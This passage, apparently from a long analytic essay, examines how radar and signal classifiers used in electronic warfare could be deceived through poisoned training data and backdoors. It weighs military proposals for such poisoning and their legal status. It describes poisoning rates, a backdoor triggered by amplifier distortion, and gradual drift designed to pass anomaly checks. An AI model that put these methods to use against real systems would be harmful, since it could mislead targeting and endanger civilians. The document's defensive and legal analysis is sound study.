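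The classifier then has to learn the new mode without forgetting the old ones. Rabie and colleagues built a system that reserves some of the network's parameters for each round of training and freezes them before the next. This would suit a war in which new modes appear one after another. But it would presumably also preserve anything false the network learned in an earlier round, so engineers would need a way to revise what it had already learned.

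### Fingerprints that might survive a change of mode

Hardware flaws add small distortions to a transmitter's signal, which differ even between transmitters of the same model. Engineers call these distortions a radio-frequency fingerprint. Vedula and colleagues compare a software-defined radar to a synthesiser that can imitate any instrument in an orchestra. A careful listener may still be able to tell one brand of synthesiser from another. If A's fingerprint stayed the same when its crew switched to an interval of 1,300 microseconds, a receiver could still recognise A.

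The latest radar data show that fingerprints exist and that a test can easily overstate their value. For *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) bought 12 software-defined radios in a single batch and used them to transmit two kinds of radar pulse in a shielded chamber. When the signal was about 316 times stronger than the noise, their best network scored above 0.98 out of 1 for both kinds. When it was ten times stronger, the network scored 0.71 for a plain pulse and 0.57 for one that swept across frequencies. When signal and noise were equally strong, it did little better than guessing.

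In that test, all of a radio's pulses of one kind came from a single four-second recording, and the team divided those pulses between training and testing. The network could therefore have scored just as high by learning some peculiarity of each recording instead of the radio's own flaws. White and colleagues warn about this general problem and designed their dataset to expose it. They used four receiver channels with different components and repeated the recordings the next day, then again after warming the radios on a hot plate at 70 degrees Celsius. They left it to later researchers to test whether a network trained under one set of conditions works under another.

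Other experiments suggest a large drop in accuracy. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites one in which it fell from 85 to 9 per cent when the training and test signals came from different surroundings. Walls, ground and buildings reflect radio waves, and the reflections alter the signal at least as much as the transmitter's flaws do. The paper also cites a loss of about 20 per cent in accuracy from small differences between receivers. A radar's fingerprint recorded by a Rivet Joint might therefore not match the one an F-35 receives from the same radar.

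A change of mode adds to these difficulties, as the experiment with seven radios showed. Zhang, Zhou and Li partly overcame it with a method that trains a network to rely on traits of the hardware rather than the modulation. When they gave it 2,000 unlabelled signals of the new type, average accuracy rose from 32 to 54 per cent, so part of the fingerprint had survived. But the method needed signals in the new mode, which an air force would not have on the first day of a war, and it assumed that every signal came from one of the seven known radios.

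Another approach treats the fingerprint as the difference between the signal a perfect transmitter would send and the one that arrives. In theory, this makes the result less sensitive to modulation, according to *Transmitter Identification via Volterra Series Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025). But an analyst must know the modulation to reconstruct the perfect signal, and a reserve mode may use an unfamiliar one. The method also loses accuracy when the signal arrives by several paths or when motion shifts its frequency. Frequency shifts are a routine problem in the air. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second directly towards a 10-gigahertz radar receives the signal about 8 kilohertz too high.

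Fingerprints may be more useful for detecting decoys. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) explains that engineers generally consider fingerprints difficult to replay, because the replaying device adds its own flaws to the signal. If an opponent places a decoy transmitter beside a real radar, analysts could notice that their pulses have different fingerprints and label them separately.

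If the crew staged the false signals with the real radar, the fingerprint would match, and analysts would have more reason to trust the recording. A fingerprint can help establish which device transmitted, but it cannot show whether the crew will transmit the same way in war.

### Library data, simulated signals and test equipment

Cognitive electronic warfare is meant to work without a fixed table, but Vedula and colleagues warn that engineers still have to train it on library data. In the two-radar example, the closed-set classifier used no table of windows in flight, but all its training data on radar A came from peacetime recordings.

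The shortage of good recordings makes this harder to fix. The RAND team cites a rule of thumb that 80 per cent of the work on a machine-learning system is collecting and preparing data. Signals from the field are often weak, unlabelled and out of date, so methods that work well for recognising faces do not transfer easily. An expert system, a program whose rules come from interviews with analysts, is an alternative that needs less battlefield data. But analysts who have studied staged signals could still write the mistake into the rules.

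Academic researchers have even less access to real recordings. Agnihotri and Kaur explain that secrecy and export rules prevent researchers from publishing operational intercepts, so they test their methods on simulated radars. The published scores therefore depend on how well the people who built the simulators imagined real radars and their crews.

Simulation can also help with withheld modes, because engineers can train a classifier on signals that a radar could send but nobody has recorded. Suppose they replace 1 per cent of A's training signals with simulated ones spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 microseconds. At 1,300 microseconds, the odds would then favour A by about 135 to 1, even though nobody had discovered the secret mode.

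That result assumes the engineers varied only A. If they vary B in the same way, the odds at 1,300 fall to about even, which fairly reflects what they know. Simulated variants can help the classifier identify the right radar only if somebody knows that A's hardware can reach 1,300 and B's cannot. A captured set or a design document could provide that knowledge. Without it, the variants still help by removing the false confidence in B.

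Vedula and colleagues warn of another risk, that a learning system may pick up quirks of the equipment that imitates enemy radars on a test range. Suppose engineers use one signal generator for A and another for B, and the clock in the first runs slightly fast. A classifier can then separate the two perfectly by the clock error, without learning anything about the radars. It would pass every test that uses those generators but fail against a real radar.

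Engineers can look for this mistake by swapping the generators, or by using one generator only for the test. They also need some recordings of real radars, since a classifier could learn a flaw that all the generators share.

### Retraining on signals that an opponent influenced

Early experiments on poisoning training data by radio dealt with frequency sharing. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) describes a simulated transmitter that listened briefly at the start of each time slot and used a neural network to judge whether the channel was free. An adversary added interference during these listening periods. The interference caused an immediate wrong decision if the network was already in use, or added false examples to the training data if the transmitter was collecting data to retrain it.

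The researchers measured how much data got through, as a percentage of what a perfect channel detector would have achieved.

| When the adversary interfered | Data that got through |
|---|---|
| Never | 98.96% |
| Only while the transmitter collected retraining data | 87.27% |
| Only while the finished network was in use | 3.13% |
| At both times | 2.72% |

Deceiving the trained network did far more damage than poisoning its training data, but it required the adversary to keep transmitting. The poisoned network kept making mistakes after the interference stopped. An adversary preparing for war might accept a smaller effect if it lasts until the fighting starts.

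The size of the effect varied greatly with the set-up. In *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019), poisoning during retraining reduced the figure to 46.43 per cent, and deceiving the finished network reduced it to 8.04 per cent. Deception again did more harm than poisoning, but poisoning did much more harm than in the other experiment. Neither result is a basis for predicting what a given number of staged signals would do to a radar classifier.

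These experiments resemble peacetime radar deception in that the adversary changed what the victim measured and left the labels alone. The transmitter's defence resembles it even more closely. The adversary listened for the receiver's acknowledgements and used them to train a network to predict when the transmitter would succeed. The transmitter deliberately made a few wrong decisions, which gave the adversary misleading examples. This raised the amount of data that got through from 3.13 to 76.04 per cent.

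The transmitter had in effect poisoned the adversary's training data by deliberately behaving oddly. It had an advantage over a radar crew because the adversary labeled its data automatically from what it overheard, while radar analysts can also use sources that the crew doesn't control.

Recent work achieves stronger results by assuming the attacker has more access. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes a simulated backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes a classifier fail only when a signal contains a particular pattern. The pattern came from distortion in the transmitter's amplifier, so it was in the signal before anyone recorded it. With 5 per cent of the training signals poisoned, the classifier put about 95 per cent of the signals containing the pattern in the class the attacker had chosen. Two earlier methods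 needed to poison 12 and 15 per cent to do as well. The defences tested did not stop the attack.

However, the simulated attacker also changed the labels of the poisoned signals, which a foreign radar crew cannot normally do. Unless analysts mislabelled its signals, the crew would need signals that do damage even when labelled correctly. Salmi and Bogucka cite earlier attacks of that kind, so correct labelling is not a complete defence. But their 95 per cent figure comes from simulating an attacker with more control than a crew would have by staging signals alone.

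### Finding the false recordings

A classifier's training data usually mixes recordings from many places, and a false group is easier to find if engineers know where each recording came from. Suppose five aircraft supplied equal shares of the recordings of Radar A, and the opponent staged all the signals that one of them recorded. Then 20 per cent of the signals would be imitations, as in the earlier example. Engineers could train five classifiers, each time leaving out the recordings from a different aircraft.

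Four of the five classifiers would still be trained on the staged recordings, which now make up a quarter of A's signals. They would put the probability of A at 1,400 microseconds at 20 per cent (0.25/1.25), while the classifier trained without the deceived aircraft would put it at almost zero. An analyst could tell from this disagreement which recordings to examine. Engineers could run the same comparison by year, by route, or by whether the radar crew probably knew that a collector was near.

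If the opponent staged signals for all five aircraft equally, all five classifiers would agree on 17 per cent, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Comparing several models trained on the same full set of data has the same limitation, because they would all inherit the error.

Aircraft that learn in flight could provide some of that variety. Vedula and colleagues note that two copies of the same system could learn differently from different surroundings and disagree about whether an emitter is a threat. They raise this as a problem for testing, but a disagreement could also be a useful warning that one aircraft has met a staged signal. Vedula and colleagues also expect aircraft in a formation to exchange data. Once the aircraft have merged what they learned, they no longer have that warning, and the false signal may have spread to all of them.

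Some defences rely on a small set of data that the opponent could not have tampered with. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) uses such a set to protect a network of devices that train a shared model, even when many of the devices are malicious. A cellular operator can build this set because the licensed users of a frequency will tell it when they are transmitting. An enemy radar crew will not, so the nearest equivalent is signals from a captured radar, or recordings of crews who believed they were in combat.

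Software can also search for training examples that look wrong. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) handles mislabelled data in transmitter identification by filtering out suspect examples, then trying to recover the good ones among them. The recovery step matters for radar because a rare true signal can look just like a false one. In the two-radar example, 1 per cent of A's recordings lay far from all the rest. A filter that removed them as suspected poison would remove the only evidence of the reserve mode, and the classifier would again choose B with odds of e^100 to 1.

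## Proposals to poison enemy training data

Military writers who discuss poisoning enemy training data propose two methods. Some want an agent or a hacker inside the organisation that builds the classifier, who could edit the training set and change the labels as well as the signals. Others would change only what the enemy's sensors record. A radar crew is limited to the second method, because it can change only what it transmits.

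### An engineer inside the enemy's laboratory

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the most direct case for secret access to training data in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on Articles of War, West Point's blog on the law of armed conflict. He wants the United States to corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI before a war starts, so that an enemy drone, for example, misidentifies American vehicles. The legal basis would be covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress.

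Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the enemy's staff would offer the best chance of success, though he also calls this the hardest and riskiest method. Other routes include a foreign laboratory, a defence contractor, a university programme and a store of training data. Unlike a radar crew, an insider could presumably swap labels, delete inconvenient recordings and find out whether colleagues had noticed the tampering.

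His evidence that such access is practical is weak. He says the idea is not hypothetical, and cites a figure that more than 90 per cent of Chinese students who come to the United States for AI doctorates stay afterwards. But people who stay in America are not building classifiers for the Chinese military, so the figure does not show that American intelligence could recruit anyone who is.

Conti expects China and Russia to defend themselves by checking where data came from, searching it for anomalies and monitoring how finished models behave. He suggests getting around these defences with either a backdoor or small distortions that add up over time.

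A radar crew could gradually distort the enemy's training data without an agent. Suppose enemy engineers reject a year's recordings of a radar if its average pulse repetition interval differs from the previous year's by more than 10 microseconds. A crew that lengthens the interval by 8 microseconds a year would pass every check and move the average by 40 microseconds in five years. It could then return to the original interval when war begins. Engineers who also compared each year with the first would notice after the second increase, when the difference reached 16 microseconds.

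Conti rejects the claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification" and says only that it may make mistakes more likely. He also sees a benefit even if the enemy only loses confidence in its AI, because commanders might go back to slower human decisions. The backdoor, however, is useful only while the enemy still trusts the system.

Retaliation is a more serious difficulty. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military and defence suppliers use open-source, commercial and foreign data. He answers that adversaries are developing these methods anyway, so the United States needs both offence and defence. This is a good argument for defence but a weaker one for attacking first, since he does not estimate whether the United States would gain more from poisoning its rivals' data than it would lose if they did the same.

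### Shaping what the enemy's sensors collect

Jacob Simpson proposed a less intrusive method in 2020 in The Forge, a publication of Australia's Department of Defence. An enemy training an AI to predict how Australia will fight a future war has no data from that war, so it must rely largely on simulations. Those simulations depend on what the enemy's intelligence officers believe about Australia. Simpson therefore recommends using counterintelligence and strategic deception to encourage the enemy to "poison their own data". He distinguishes this from "forced" poisoning, in which hackers insert false data directly.

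He expects the advantage to be greatest at the start of a war and then to fade as the enemy's system learns from its mistakes. How quickly it fades would depend on how quickly the enemy can label new data and retrain. A system that learns continuously could also be misled gradually. If it treats a sudden rise in transport flights as a sign of attack, Australia could increase its flights slowly until the system classified the higher number as normal.

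In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute describe the same kind of deception as a threat to American systems. In their example, the United States is collecting photographs of an enemy's armoured vehicles to train a classifier. The enemy knows this and paints a red star on every vehicle that might be under surveillance. In war it removes the stars, and the classifier overlooks the vehicles.

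The labels are all correct, since every photograph marked as an enemy vehicle does show one. The trick works if the star predicts the right answer so well that learning the shape of the hull or turret would barely improve the classifier's accuracy. It is fragile, because a few vehicles without stars could undo it. If 500 of 10,000 photographs of enemy vehicles showed no star, a classifier that relied only on the star would miss those 5 per cent, and further training would push it to use other features. Engineers could also see the star and edit it out of the photographs, which would be harder to do with the echo of an F-35's radar reflectors.

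In *Military Deception*, RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) consider how AI could help the side that is hiding. They point out that an armed force can model its own equipment from complete and accurate data, while its opponent has to train on recordings that are noisy, incomplete and possibly false. They suggest that a force could add artificial features to its genuine signals traffic, so that the opponent rarely collects a clean example. A generative adversarial network could design these features. One part of the program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves through the competition.

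For a radar, this would combine withholding with false signals. The radar would transmit its real pulses mixed with invented ones, much as the British surrounded the real Gee pulses with others in 1941. Although the hiding side knows its own radar, it does not know which recordings the opponent has or what the opponent's classifier has learned from them. Geist and Blumenthal also acknowledge that deception takes resources a commander could use for fighting, and that it is worse than useless if the enemy recognizes it.

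### The comparison with Operation Quicksilver

Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell compare poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, an Allied deception before the invasion of Normandy in 1944. The Allies invented an army under General George Patton to mislead the Germans about where to concentrate their defences. In their comparison, the invented army corresponds to the poisoned data, German analysis to the model, and the decision about defences to the model's output.

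The comparison is right about the general method of supplying false raw material and letting the enemy draw the wrong conclusion. But in machine-learning terms, Quicksilver looks more like evasion. The Allies wanted German analysts to apply their usual methods to false evidence and count an army that did not exist. The Allies did not need to change those methods, and the deception might have failed if they had. Painting a star on equipment and removing it in war works differently, because it changes how the enemy recognises real equipment. Jones's attempt to pass Gee off as a copied beam system is a closer match from the same war.

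### Chinese writing on "counter-AI warfare"

*To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, a November 2025 Defense One article by Tye Graham and Peter Singer, describes Chinese military writers' ideas for targeting an opponent's AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses the term "counter-AI warfare" for operations against data, algorithms and computing power. Graham and Singer attribute this division to a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper.

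In operations against data, forces may inject junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's training set. They may also feed it misleading signals by using coatings and transmitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of a different one, and by imitating that vehicle's engine vibration. Operations against algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. The PLA's options against computing power range from strikes on data centres to flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors, according to Graham and Singer.

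Most examples of actual practice are evasion. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground, one side set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. The other side, using an AI-assisted targeting system, fired at them, gave away its own positions and lost more than half its firing units. Chinese companies also sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and equipment that generates false target signals. If foreign satellites and aircraft recorded such decoys in peacetime, the recordings could end up in a training set, but Graham and Singer do not report that anyone has used decoys for that purpose.

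An earlier Chinese article, a PLA Daily (2020) column on the risks of AI in war, treated the same weakness as a danger to any military that relied on AI. It warned that algorithms based on big data were still fragile when the data were poisoned, and that breaking into a potential enemy's systems was normal. These articles show what Chinese officers are discussing but are not evidence of orders or operations.

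### No known case against a military classifier

There is no public evidence that any state has poisoned the training data of another state's military classifier. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a survey for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four representative cases, none of which involves a military classifier.

| Case | What happened | State involved? |
|---|---|---|
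| Tay, 2016 | Users' messages quickly changed the behaviour of a Microsoft chatbot | No |
| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Small changes to widely copied sources could reach large training sets | No |
| Pravda network, 2014–2025 | A Russian-linked network put manipulated content where language models might learn from it | Yes |
| Warfarin, 2018 | Researchers showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model used for a blood-thinning drug | No |

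Hershkovitz also discusses hypothetical attacks on military systems. Poisoned data could, for example, make a model miss enemy forces or mistake friendly forces for enemies. He adds that the resulting errors may look like the ordinary decline in a model's performance as its data go out of date. The victim might therefore never discover the attack, and the attacker would have good reason to keep it secret. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, but it does mean that the proposals rest on laboratory results and historical comparisons.

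### Does poisoning have a precedent?

Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, doubts the historical comparisons. In Articles of War's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026), he calls poisoning a friction point in international law "without any solid historical precedent". He argues that it differs from sabotage in three ways. A saboteur who contaminates an armoured vehicle's petrol causes damage soon afterwards, while poisoned data may do nothing until a war years later. The petrol affects few civilians, but civilian and military organisations share datasets, so poisoned data can spread to both. Once a model has learned from poisoned data, engineers may not be able to remove the effect completely.

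White seems to have in mind someone who tampers with a dataset. His reasons apply less well to a state that controls only its own radar signals.

A crew may transmit a false signal years before anyone relies on it, but such delays are not new. The British began hiding Gee almost seven months before its first large raid, and stealth aircraft may carry reflectors for years before a war. Sabotage can also take effect slowly. In Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen cite the Farewell Dossier. In the early 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union obtain software with hidden faults, which Corn and Jensen say eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. Some later writers doubt that the disaster happened.

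Misleading radar signals usually involve civilians less, because recordings of a missile radar go into military threat libraries and are of little use to hospitals and relief agencies. But if the radar imitates a civilian transmitter, the false recordings could affect how a military classifier treats the real transmitter.

The damage is also easier to reverse. An analyst can delete a false library entry, and Lockheed Martin's engineers retrained their F-35 model within minutes. Hershkovitz considers retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy, and it is far more practical for a small radar classifier than for a large language model. Identifying the false recordings is still hard, and if the opponent staged them all, engineers have no clean data to retrain on.

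White's statement is therefore stronger for tampering with shared datasets than for deceptive transmissions. He is also making a legal point, which a military precedent does not settle. Past deceptions can show that states have long misled each other's analysts, but not that they agreed on rules for doing so.

### What the law allows in peacetime

Corn and Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI, though they say they are not recommending it. They think data poisoning would be unlikely to count as a use of force, which the United Nations Charter generally prohibits. A separate rule prohibits a state from intervening in another's affairs by coercing it in a matter it has the right to decide for itself. Whether data poisoning breaks that rule depends on the result the attacker intends. Corrupting data to dictate China's actions might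 break it, while a limited operation that only slowed China's research might not. They find no rule that makes sabotage by computer unlawful in itself.

The case against deceptive transmissions is weaker still, though this is an inference from their argument about cyber operations. A crew that transmits a misleading signal from its own territory does not enter a foreign computer or alter anyone's files. The foreign state chooses to listen, and its analysts decide what to believe. That is hard to describe as coercion. Other rules, such as those on interference with civilian frequencies, may still limit the transmission.

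White thinks the law is least adequate in peacetime. The law of armed conflict begins to apply when a conflict exists, and an earlier peacetime act does not come under its rules even if the harm appears during a war. He suggests drawing on the Martens Clause, under which humanitarian principles still give people some protection in cases the law-of-war treaties do not cover. White admits that the usual view confines the clause to armed conflict, and that applying it more widely would not produce detailed rules.

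White also cites Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, but she did not conclude, as he says, that poisoning falls into a legal gap. Her article *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) reports a panel discussion on AI in cyber operations and concludes that the question for now is "not where the law is lacking" but whether states will apply it carefully. It mainly concerns armed conflict, where White also considers the law fairly adequate, so the two may disagree less than his summary implies.

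### What the law allows in war

The law of war permits ruses, which are deceptions that break no other rule. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that an expert manual on air and missile warfare lists false electronic signals among permitted ruses. If a false signal makes an enemy missile hit the wrong place, the law normally treats the strike as an attack by the side that fired. That side must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions.

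Interfering with the enemy's system can shift some of those duties to the side that interferes. If the interference itself counts as an attack, that side must check what the system is likely to hit and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding work by international experts, assigns these duties to someone who intends to make an enemy weapon strike chosen targets, civilians or targets at random. It does not appear to assign them to someone who only foresees that the weapon will strike at random. Kwik would include that case too, because the weapon's owner often cannot detect the manipulation before it does harm.

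By this test, poisoning is less likely to count as an attack than a backdoor, because someone who poisons a model usually cannot know when, where or how the enemy will use it, while someone with a backdoor can choose when the model fails. Peacetime radar deception is even more remote from its effects than most poisoning, since the crew may not know whether anyone recorded the signal or trained a classifier on it.

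Some deceptions are unlawful even in war. The law forbids perfidy, which includes killing or injuring an enemy by pretending to have legal protection and then betraying the enemy's trust. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, which White and Kwik wrote with Dora Velenczei for Articles of War in 2026, describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmit humanitarian identification codes. The enemy's AI holds its fire, and the convoy then launches armed drones. Copying a medical aircraft's signals to get close enough to attack is also a pretence of legal protection, but changing a missile radar's pulse interval is not.

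It is less clear whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy. In 2024, Kwik preferred the view that perfidy requires a deceived human, because a machine has no beliefs to betray. In 2026, he and his co-authors argued that an act can be perfidy if a false signal causes a machine to withhold fire. Otherwise, they reasoned, the armed force that programmed its systems most faithfully to respect medical convoys would be the easiest to exploit. They left open exactly where the line between electronic warfare and perfidy lies.

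### When the classifier mistakes civilians for targets

The danger to civilians depends on which mistake the deception causes. A weapon usually fires less if its classifier overlooks a tank or a missile radar, and Kwik sees little extra risk to civilians in that case. If the classifier detects targets that are not there, the weapon may fire at a place where people are. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell's red stars could cause both mistakes, because the enemy could remove the stars from its own vehicles and then paint them on civilian ones.

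Deception can kill civilians even when the deceiver does not want them to die. Kwik recalls that during the Second World War, British intelligence sent Germany false reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets.

A radar could create a similar danger by imitating a civilian transmitter. Suppose a missile radar copies a civilian weather radar in a fifth of its peacetime transmissions. If the training data contain equal numbers of signals from the two, a classifier would give any weather radar signal a 17 per cent chance of coming from the missile radar, as in the earlier example of radars A and B. If there are actually 100 weather radars for every missile radar, and all transmit equally often, the true chance is about 0.2 per cent (0.2/100.2). Military collectors concentrate on threats, so their data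 could easily contain too many missile radars. A pilot might then fire an anti-radiation missile at a weather radar, whose operators have no reason to switch it off.

Conti also sees a political risk that if a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States, especially after finding signs of tampering. He recommends targeting only military systems and designing any trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. An insider might be able to set such limits, but a radar crew cannot, because it does not control which classifier learns from its signals or where the enemy uses that classifier.

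The enemy would still be responsible for its own weapons. The panel that Bobenrieth describes concluded that commanders must watch for signs of unintended behavior by an AI system, including behavior caused by poisoned data. A commander using a radar classifier could require evidence from another source, such as a photograph of the site, before anyone fires at a transmitter the classifier has identified.
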